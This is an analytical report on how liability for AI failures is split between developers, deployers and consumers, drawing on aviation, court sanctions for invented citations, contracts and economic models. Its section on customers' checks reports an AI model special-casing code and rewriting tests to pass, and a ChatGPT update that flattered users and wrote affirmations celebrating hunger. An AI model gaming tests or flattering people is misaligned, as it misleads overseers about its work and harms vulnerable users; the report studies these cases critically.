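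Goldberg and Zipursky also thought that Polinsky and Shavell trusted markets and regulators too much. They doubted that any area of law could meet the statistical standard by which Polinsky and Shavell judged product liability. They admitted that product lawsuits are expensive and sometimes unpredictable, but thought these problems called for smaller reforms.

Part of the disagreement is about what the law is for, which better accident statistics would not settle. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that people should be able to hold a company accountable when it wrongfully injures them, while Polinsky and Shavell leave fairness out of their calculation.

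The two sides disagree about whether lost sales and regulation make sellers careful enough without lawsuits, not about whether sellers respond to losses. The accident studies provide some support for Polinsky and Shavell's view of widely sold products, but they are too crude to justify abolishing liability.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

A deployer that can't retrain the model it uses is like the owner of an old plane. The aviation study suggests that deployers who bear more of the loss will avoid using AI for some risky work and take more cheap precautions, such as checking permissions.

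The comparison with aviation is weaker for AI developers. The makers of old planes had finished their work decades earlier, while an AI developer can keep changing a model after customers start using it. If customers bore more of the loss, they might monitor more and the developer might test less. The aviation study can't show which effect would be larger, because only the planes' owners could still change how much care they took.

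In disputes about AI agents, as in the one over cash machines, the company that runs the system often holds the records, so a customer who says an agent made a payment without permission may be unable to prove it. A company can avoid a loss, as the British banks did, by demanding proof that customers can't get, and can then fail to learn from their complaints. The burden of proof could therefore matter as much as the rule on who is liable.

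The aviation study would be hard to repeat with AI. Accidents are rare even among small planes, so researchers comparing two equal groups would need about 150,000 planes in each group for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an 11% fall. Aviation has a register of aircraft, official investigations and surveys of hours flown. The AI Incident Database collects reports of failures, but nobody has a full count of the systems in use, so researchers can't calculate an accident rate from the reports.

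AI systems also change much faster than planes. The same basic aircraft design may fly for decades, while a developer may replace the model behind a customer's product several times a year. A firm's past record is therefore a poor guide to its present risk, which makes it harder to base premiums on that record, as workers' compensation does for large employers.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts assess innovative products less reliably than familiar ones, and that a bias against new risks could keep safer products off the market. Liability could also make new AI models so expensive that customers keep using older, less reliable ones, much like the ageing of the aircraft fleet, though cheaper models or rapid improvement could prevent this.

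Some AI products fit Polinsky and Shavell's conditions better than others. The best-known chatbots have many users and attract constant press attention, so their developers could lose many sales after an obvious failure. But a hiring system that rejects good applicants causes the kind of harm that Polinsky and Shavell say buyers rarely notice. Their argument also relies on regulators. The drugs they discuss must pass clinical trials and the aircraft must meet detailed safety standards, but few AI products face comparable checks before sale.

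## Do AI developers and their customers check for the failures that cost them?

Researchers have no accident rate for AI, so they rely on weaker evidence, such as surveys of managers and faults that customers noticed and developers then tried to fix. Public court records are unusually detailed about one group of customers, lawyers who filed citations that an AI model had invented.

### Code written to pass the test

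Programmers often ask an AI model to write code and then run automated tests on it. Suppose the code should calculate the shipping cost of any parcel, and the tests try five parcels. The model could pass by writing code that returns the right price for those five and nothing useful for any other. Programmers call this special-casing. It is an expensive fault for customers because their own tests don't catch it.

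Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety report published with the model in February 2025, that the model sometimes returned the expected answers instead of solving the task, usually after several failed attempts at a real solution. It also sometimes rewrote the tests. Anthropic blamed its training process, which had rewarded the model for passing tests, and partly fixed the problem before the release.

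Programmers who used the model complained about the same habit. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts of this kind on tasks that invite them. This roughly fits Hanson's argument, since the fault hurt paying customers and the developer worked on it. But a 65% reduction can still leave many failures. If the old model had cheated on 40% of those tasks, the new ones would still cheat on 14%. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, on models it has since replaced.

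Anthropic had found the fault in testing before any customer did, and it sold the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, because customers choose between whole models, and one that writes better code on most tasks may be worth buying even if it cheats on a few. A developer in this position has reason to reduce the cheating in its next model but little reason to delay the current one.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

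On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. Automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Staff had discussed flattery as a risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

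The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Users quickly noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

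OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and started the full withdrawal on Monday. The response was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting even a few days could reach many people.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. It had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. It said that these problems, and problems with a model's personality, could now stop a release even when the A/B test looked good. It also said it was adding tests for flattery, would give more weight to its expert testers and might let volunteers try some versions early. The account of what happened inside the company comes from OpenAI itself.

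The withdrawal is fairly good evidence that a developer will act on an embarrassing fault, but weaker evidence that customers' reactions lead developers to the right faults, because users in the A/B test had approved of this one. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem is general. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they reward answers that agree with them more reliably than answers that correct them. A developer that trains on approval will therefore tend to get a flattering model, and commercial pressure makes this worse. *Position* is a position paper and relies on earlier studies for this claim.

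A developer that cared only about profit might still want to keep its chatbot from flattering users. Someone who loses money on a business plan that ChatGPT praised may stop paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, while the business may take two years to fail, and its owner may never connect the failure with the chatbot.

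The flattery in the April update was also unusually obvious. A model that flattered people a little less might have done just as well in the A/B test without provoking complaints, and OpenAI would then have had no commercial reason to withdraw it.

### What firms say about their own checks

Deployers can do some of their own checking before they trust an AI system with real work. People often use two survey figures as a proxy for how much checking deployers do, and both appear in the July 2026 insurance report by Trout and colleagues.

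Trout and colleagues cite a January 2026 World Economic Forum article by J. Apotheker, which reports that 60% of business leaders had slowed their adoption of AI. Slowing down is a precaution. Aircraft owners took a similar one after 1994 by using their old planes less. But a manager can postpone an AI project for a year and then start it without ever testing the system.

The other is that only one in five businesses has a mature model for governing autonomous agents. This comes from *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a January 2026 report by the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte sells advice on AI, so it has something to gain if managers feel unprepared. Governance is also much broader than testing, and typically covers who may approve an agent, what the agent may do and who is responsible for it. A large bank could have written rules on all of this and seldom look at what its agents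 do, and a three-person company with no written rules might read every message its agent sends. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of firms test or monitor their agents.

Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between Deloitte's one in five and a survey of underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer will accept. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues may well be right, but "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and the underwriters' clients may differ from the businesses that answered Deloitte.

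All three figures are based on what people said about firms. Survey respondents may describe a policy that staff ignore, or may not know about checks that engineers run on their own initiative. A better study would count how many agents firms actually tested before use, how often someone read the logs, and how many failures they found this way.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and AI models sometimes invent such decisions. The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it and may personally have to pay a penalty if it cites an invented case. Anyone with access to a legal database can easily check whether a case exists. If having to pay for a failure were enough to make people check for it, we would expect lawyers to rarely file invented cases.

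The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, records that two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

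It did not end the problem. Charlotin listed 1,455 cases worldwide in May 2026. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports 2,203 in October, of which 1,264 date from 2026. In 933 of them, someone cited a real decision for a point it does not support, which is harder to notice than a made-up one.

People without a lawyer account for about 59% of the American entries. They often can't afford a legal database and may not know that AI models invent cases, so the entries involving lawyers are the better test. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the lawyers' entries in a copy of the database from 12 October 2026 and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460.

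### Why the count is not a rate

Lawyers may have become more careful even though the number of bad briefs rose from 207 in 2025 to 460 in 2026. If they filed 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in 2025 and 300,000 in 2026, the rate of bad briefs would have fallen from about 2.1 per thousand to 1.5. If they filed only 150,000 in 2026, the rate would have risen to about 3.1. Nobody counts the briefs that lawyers write with AI, so we don't know whether the rate rose or fell.

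Whatever the number is, it must be large compared with the cases in the database. American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* A single case can involve many filings.

The database also depends on people noticing fake citations. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, so part of the increase may come from better detection. Charlotin says that he tracks only decisions in which a court discusses a fake citation, and he includes some in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The database misses invented cases that lawyers find and delete before filing.

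Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would make the count of sanctions more complete, but it still wouldn't include the number of filings. Researchers could get a rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

### The penalties

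| Case | Decided | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York) | June 2023 | $5,000 for two lawyers and their firm |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado) | November 2023 | Suspension of a year and a day, of which the lawyer served 90 days |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon) | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest sum for an American lawyer in the database |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit) | February 2026 | $2,500 |
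| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit) | June 2026 | $2,500 each for the lawyers and six months' suspension from practice before that court |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (New York) | February and October 2026 | The client lost the case; the lawyer owes $38,878 |

Most lawyers in the database were punished less severely than this. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers (about 27%) listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. About 20% listed a professional sanction. The rest include warnings and orders to explain, though some records are incomplete.

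Courts also treat similar conduct very differently. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer had to pay the other side more than $55,000 in fees and the judge recommended that the Alabama bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. But false citations can also lead only to a strongly worded paragraph, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) suggests that this inconsistency may encourage some people to gamble.

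Checking a brief can be worth the cost even if a lawyer who thinks only about the fine would skip it. Suppose the check takes two hours that the lawyer could otherwise sell for $250 each, for a total cost of $500. If the only risk is a $3,000 fine, the check pays only when an unchecked brief has more than a one-in-six chance of leading to that fine. But the lawyer also risks humiliation, lost clients and suspension. If the lawyer believes that skipping the check carries even a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in future income, the expected loss is $1,000, twice the cost of the check.

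Many of the lawyers probably never made that calculation. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that in many, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads, too little support and misplaced trust in colleagues. Large firms may check more carefully because they have the staff, but most American law practices are small, so small firms would account for many of the cases even if every firm were equally careless.

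The lawyer in the *Flycatcher* case kept submitting false citations even after he knew the risk and knew he would be held responsible. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in his brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. While she was still considering a penalty, he submitted a further brief with another nonexistent case.

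Others bore some of the consequences, however. The judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the lawsuit without a trial. The client was much less able than the lawyer to check the citations. Opposing lawyers and judges also spend time searching for cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a judge in Texas received a brief in which the only real case was the one that opposing counsel had supplied.

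Judges have concluded that small penalties don't stop lawyers from filing citations they haven't checked. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes one who wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." But judges see only the lawyers who failed to check, so they can't tell how many others check because of the penalties.

### Whether the tools have improved

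Developers have known about invented citations since at least 2023, and their products appear by name in the publicity. But courts fine the lawyer, not the company that made the tool. A developer loses money only if lawyers stop buying its tool, so its incentive to fix the fault is weaker than the lawyer's incentive to catch it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the fault was disappearing by giving 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model, released between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases. Early versions invented or misnamed about 25% of the cases they cited. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest they tested. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so readers had more to check.

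Demir cites an evaluation in which even commercial legal research tools gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, although their sellers had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. General-purpose models gave false answers to 58% or more. A lawyer who believed the marketing had little reason to spend two hours checking the answers.

Demir's own experiment, from October 2026, used newer models. He gave them a passage from a court opinion and several possible descriptions of what a court had decided in an earlier case, and asked which one fit the passage. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions he had removed the right answer, so the model should have chosen "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions. The task is artificial, and most of the models were small and cheap, but it resembles a lawyer asking for a case to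 support a point when no such case exists.

The same experiment suggests that better checking need not be expensive. Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. When he accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model agreed with it, wrong citations fell by half. The models he tested cost less than a dollar per thousand questions.

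The larger cost is the time a person spends on false alarms. The most cautious decision model in Demir's experiment rejected every option in 26% of the questions that had a right answer. Liu and colleagues tested an automated checker built on GPT-5. It caught 84% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs, but its scores imply that more than half of its warnings were about citations that were fine. It reliably spotted cases that don't exist, but those are also the errors a lawyer can most easily catch by looking up the citation.

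## How do contracts and law divide the cost between developers and customers?

A lawyer who pays a fine for citing a case that an AI model invented is unlikely to get the money back from the developer. Developers write their contracts so that customers bear most of the cost of wrong answers. The law overrides these terms in some cases, mainly to protect individual consumers.

### What developers promise to pay

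Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require businesses that build on its models to decide whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. These businesses must also warn their users to check factual claims. Anthropic provides the models' answers "as is", without promising that they are accurate.

A customer that still has a valid claim can't recover lost profits, revenue, goodwill or data. For any other loss, Anthropic pays at most the fees the customer paid it over the previous 12 months. As far as the law allows, this cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent or could have foreseen the loss.

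OpenAI uses a similar cap. A version of its *Business Terms* from when it still sold ChatGPT Team limited the company's liability to 12 months of payments, except for gross negligence (extreme carelessness), deliberate misconduct and its promises to cover certain lawsuits. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by the contract-tracking website ConductAtlas, gives the same limit. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers are responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf and must set limits and review the agents' actions.

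Such caps appear to be common. The contract-rating firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, according to State of AI, an unsigned website.

Suppose an online shop pays Anthropic $60,000 a year, and one weekend its AI agent sends thousands of orders to the wrong addresses. The shop spends $200,000 on replacements and extra staff, and loses $300,000 in profit because customers leave. Even if it proves that Anthropic broke the contract, which would be hard because Anthropic never promised correct answers, it can't claim the lost profit, and the cap limits its claim for the other $200,000 to $60,000. It recovers 12% of its $500,000 loss, before legal costs.

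In the earlier worked example, a company that bore 12% of the loss would spend about 2 on testing, compared with 43 if it bore the whole loss. The cap also gives Anthropic little reason to make failures smaller. A change that halved the shop's repair bill to $100,000 would save Anthropic nothing, because it would still owe $60,000.

Losing the shop as a customer could cost Anthropic more than the claim. If half the fees are profit and the shop would have stayed another five years, Anthropic loses $150,000 in profit.

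Developers accept much more liability for copyright claims. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Microsoft, Adobe, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had all offered business customers some protection by around the end of 2023. If a photographer sues the shop over a picture that the model generated, Anthropic will defend the shop and pay any damages the court awards. The cap doesn't apply to this promise, called an indemnity, so Anthropic would pay a $500,000 judgment in full. That is over eight times the most it would pay for the lost orders.

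The indemnity has exceptions. Anthropic doesn't cover a claim that arises because the customer altered the picture or should have known that using it would infringe someone's rights. OpenAI also refuses to pay if the customer switched off its filters or safety features, and it gives no indemnity for products it is still testing.

This difference makes some sense. The developer chose the training data, and the shop can't compare a picture with every photograph ever published. But it can check an address before sending a parcel.

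Customers also make promises to developers. Under the older OpenAI terms, a customer must cover third-party claims against OpenAI that relate to the customer's own application. If someone sued OpenAI over harm done by the shop's chatbot, the shop might have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

Software suppliers capped their liability long before AI agents existed. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at around $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. If the cap were $5 million, Delta could recover at most 1% of its loss from CrowdStrike.

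Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, accusing it of gross negligence and arguing that it would have found the fault if it had tried the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems for its slow recovery and pointed out that other airlines had resumed normal service sooner. In May 2025 the judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. The judge ruled that Delta's allegations could support a case if they were true, but did not decide whether they were.

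CrowdStrike and Delta may both be right. CrowdStrike could have sent the update to a few machines first, at little cost. Delta could not test the update because CrowdStrike installed such updates automatically, but Delta could have prepared to restore its computers faster.

After the failure, CrowdStrike said it would release these updates in stages and give customers more control over when they received them. It made these changes even though its contracts limited what most customers could claim. Its shares had fallen by about a third within a few weeks, so it had strong reasons to reassure customers and investors whatever the courts decided.

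### Who can prevent the failure most cheaply

Economists and legal scholars often argue that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose agents built on a model sometimes delete live databases. The developer could train the model to ask for permission first, at a cost of $1 million, or each deployer could block deletion commands for $2,000. Blocking is cheaper if there are 100 deployers, because it costs $200,000 in total, but for 10,000 deployers it would cost $20 million, so the developer should train the model instead.

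Often both the developer and the deployer should take steps to prevent or limit losses. If deployers bear the whole loss, they have good reason to keep backups, but the developer has little direct reason to improve the model. If the developer bears the whole loss, deployers may neglect their backups.

A negligence rule can give both developers and customers a reason to take care. A developer that runs all the tests a court would consider sensible expects to pay nothing. Its customers then expect to bear any remaining losses, so they have reason to prevent them. But this works only if courts can tell which tests were sensible, which is hard when both models and testing methods change every few months.

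### Safety work by the developer and its customers

In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work first, and each deployer, such as a travel agency, then adds as much more as it wants. Suppose the work is counted in training examples and a deployer wants 100 in total. If the developer supplies the equivalent of 60, the deployer adds 40. If the developer instead supplies 80, the deployer adds only 20, so the system is no safer. The developer makes the system safer only if it supplies more than 100, in which case the deployer adds nothing.

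The developer's examples are less relevant to any particular business than the business's own, so it has to collect more than 60 to match 60 of theirs. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, will probably learn more from the agency's own disputes over cancelled bookings than from general legal questions. With a fairly mild discount in Tsoy's formula (an exponent of 0.9), the developer needs about 95 examples to match 60 of the agency's.

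But the developer's work helps every deployer. If ten deployers each add 40 examples, they collect 400 in total, while the developer could have brought all ten up to 100 by collecting about 70 more. The developer may still choose not to, because its fees would recover only part of what the deployers save.

Tsoy finds that the developer does as much safety work or more if it charges a flat subscription instead of a price for each piece of text the model processes. A price per use raises the deployer's cost for each sale, so the deployer sells less, which leaves less profit for the developer to bargain over.

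Because deployers top up what the developer supplies, if a regulator required the developer to supply 80 instead of 60, each deployer would cut its own work from 40 to 20. The rule might save money, but it would not prevent any accidents. To make the systems safer, the regulator would have to require more than 100 from the developer or set a higher standard for the deployers' finished products.

Competition for each other's customers can also lead deployers to do more safety work than is good for their combined profits. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to two invented markets, setting the amount the deployers choose at 100 in each. It assumes that doubling the number of examples halves the accident costs that training can reduce.

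| Market | Deployers choose | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and buyers' benefit combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deployers with fairly different products | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 10 deployers with similar products | 100 | 38 | 85 |

The ten similar firms do far more safety work than would maximise their joint profit. The two different firms also do more than would maximise their joint profit, but less than would be best if buyers' benefit from the products were also counted.

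None of these figures includes the direct harm that accidents do to buyers. Firms can therefore do more safety work than is most profitable for them and still do too little to protect people. When Tsoy adds this harm, the best amount of safety work usually rises if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can't, the best amount can fall, because safer systems are cheaper to run. Firms then sell more of the product, and more of the unavoidable accidents happen. These results don't extend to catastrophes, which Tsoy leaves out and which may not become steadily rarer with more training.

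In an appendix, Tsoy considers a law that moves part of the deployers' liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the cost, and total safety work stays the same. But if the law makes the developer pay for harm that nobody paid for before, the firms do more safety work, provided that training can prevent most of that harm.

This suggests that how a developer and its deployers divide liability may not matter much, since they can adjust the price to compensate. But they can bargain over safety work only if the deployers know how much of it the developer has done.

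### When customers can't see the developer's work

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes that customers know roughly how accurate AI is in general but can't see what a particular developer has done to improve its system. Improving the system therefore doesn't by itself let the developer charge more, so the developer improves it only if it would otherwise have to pay for the harm the system causes.

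The customer in their model, whom they call the operator, might be a doctor deciding whether to perform a risky surgery. She asks an AI system that sometimes hallucinates, and a hallucinated answer is no better than a coin toss. If it recommends the surgery, she can follow the advice, ignore it or pay to check it. A check catches only some hallucinations. If the surgery harms the patient, she or the developer must pay compensation, and her reputation suffers either way.

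If the doctor is liable for harm caused by the system's advice, she checks the advice whenever checking is worth the effort, because she pays for all the harm. But the developer then has no reason to improve the system. Making the developer liable gives it that reason, but the doctor may then follow the advice without checking because someone else will pay.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with invented values. The operation is worth 4 to the doctor, but 30% of such operations would harm the patient. The harm costs the patient 20 and the doctor 4 in lost reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these values, a liable doctor ignores an AI system if fewer than about 14% of its answers are reliable, and trusts it without checking if more than about 89% are. She checks when reliability is between those two levels, but never checks if the developer is liable.

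| Reliable answers at the start | If the doctor is liable | If the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | She checks and the AI system stays the same; total benefit 1.12 | She doesn't check and the developer improves the system to 63%; total benefit 0.99 |
| 80% | She checks and the AI system stays the same; total benefit 2.04 | She doesn't check and the developer improves the system to 89%; total benefit 2.19 |

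The total benefit is what remains after subtracting the harm and the cost of checks and improvements. In this example, making the developer liable produces a larger total benefit once about 65% of answers are reliable at the start. De Chiara and colleagues find more generally that making the operator liable can be better only if it leads her to check. They therefore expect the best rule to change over time. While AI systems are mediocre, the operator's checks may be worth more than the developer's improvements, but the improvements are worth more once the systems are good enough to use without checking.

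The lawyers who filed invented citations were liable for them and still didn't check. Unlike the doctor in the model, many of them didn't know how unreliable AI systems were. Operator liability loses its main advantage when operators don't check.

Better checks by the operator can also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent errors. If doctors become better at catching hallucinations, a liable developer expects to pay for fewer of them and may therefore do less to prevent them. De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer may cut prevention too far, because it ignores how greater accuracy benefits the doctor.

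One compromise would make the developer liable only if the doctor had checked the system's advice. Doctors would then have a strong reason to check, and the developer would still have a reason to improve the system as long as doctors checked it. But doctors might also run pointless checks to protect themselves, and a court would need proof that a check had taken place. Once the system was good enough that doctors stopped checking, the developer would no longer be liable and would have no reason to improve it further.

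If customers could see how accurate each system was, they would pay more for a better one. De Chiara and colleagues show that making the operator liable would then give both sides the right incentives. Independent tests with published results could help customers judge accuracy, if the tests measured the failures customers care about. But a developer with many customers would still recover only part of the value of its improvements, as in Tsoy's model.

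Today's contracts come close to making the operator liable for wrong answers, but they are closer to making the developer liable for copyright infringement. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims could encourage people to use its AI and commit Microsoft to doing more to prevent infringement.

### When the law decides

A contract between a developer and a deployer doesn't decide what the deployer owes its own customers. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada had to honour the discount anyway, as AI Central's *The coverage gap* recounts.

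In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page of its website, which gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

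The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a deployer whose supplier requires it to check the AI system's answers may be unable to pass that duty on to consumers. This gives the deployer a good reason to monitor its chatbot, though the 812 dollars Air Canada had to pay would not fund much monitoring. The bad publicity probably mattered more to the airline.

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and De Chiara and colleagues note that it extends the definition of a product to software and AI systems. The new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old directive still covers earlier ones.

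An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some situations. A company can't use a contract to avoid liability under the directive. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this may include the developer of a model used inside another company's product.

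But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use for work. If an AI assistant deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the assistant's maker. PocketOS could not claim under the directive for its business database, nor could the online shop for its lost orders. The liability caps in contracts between businesses therefore remain important.

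The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. De Chiara and colleagues write that it would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damages, and that its withdrawal left parts of the law unclear.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Cars roughly illustrate the two ways of assigning responsibility. With a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and is normally responsible for a crash. A robotaxi such as Waymo's has no human driver, so the company that runs it bears much more of the cost of a crash.

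The driver's responsibility doesn't always protect the manufacturer from liability. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked car in Florida and killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides, while the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. In August 2025 a jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The driver had strong reasons to watch the road but didn't. People find it hard to keep watching a system that almost always works, so making them pay for its failures may not get them to monitor it much.

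A robotaxi company can lose far more than the cost of one accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

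The safety figures seem to support making the operating company responsible. Waymo's researchers report that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found little evidence that partial driving automation prevents crashes.

But the two kinds of car differ in many other ways. Waymo chooses where its cars drive and can keep them off roads they handle badly, while a Tesla owner may use driver assistance on almost any road. Waymo's cars also carry more sensors, and the company maintains the cars and has staff who can help them remotely. Some states also require robotaxi companies to hold permits, which regulators can revoke.

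Safer systems may also lead companies to accept liability. A company will remove the driver and accept responsibility for crashes only once it believes its system is safe enough. Robotaxis would then have fewer crashes than cars with driver assistance even if liability had no effect on how carefully companies tested them.

A fairer test would compare similar software under both arrangements. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using a version of the software it sells to drivers. But Tesla limited the service to part of the city and put employees in the cars to watch for mistakes, and either precaution could explain a lower crash rate.

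## Why do firms that bear the cost still miss failures?

A robotaxi company that pays for every crash still can't fix a fault it hasn't found. Rare faults may never show up in testing, and an AI system may behave differently in tests than in use. Even when an employee finds a fault, the managers who could fix it may not hear about it, or may have personal reasons to release the product anyway.

### How much testing a rare failure takes

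Suppose a company tries an AI agent on 300 orders and it handles every one correctly. The agent could still have an error rate of 1 in 100, because an agent with that error rate would get all 300 right about 5% of the time.

The same calculation works for any number of tests. If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests with no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 300,000 tests without a failure.

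| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Failures for a customer with 10,000 tasks a year | Failures for a developer serving a billion tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 a year | 10 million a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 a year | 100,000 a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in ten years | 10,000 a year |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 in a century | 1,000 a year |

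If one of the 300,000 tests fails, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 63,000. Restoring the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 470,000 tests in total, with no second failure. The company could instead retrain the model to remove the fault, but then the earlier tests would have been run on a model it no longer uses.

This much testing may not be worth the money for a single customer. Suppose each test costs $1 to run and check, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks costs $500,000. A customer with 10,000 tasks a year would lose an average of $50,000 a year to this failure, so it has little reason to spend $300,000 on tests, especially if it expects to replace the model within a year or two. For a developer serving a billion tasks a year, the same tests would cost 0.03 cents per task.

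The tests also have to resemble real work. Trying the same order 300,000 times is hardly better than trying it once. The formula applies only if failures occur at random, but a hacker searches for an input that causes a failure and then uses it on purpose.

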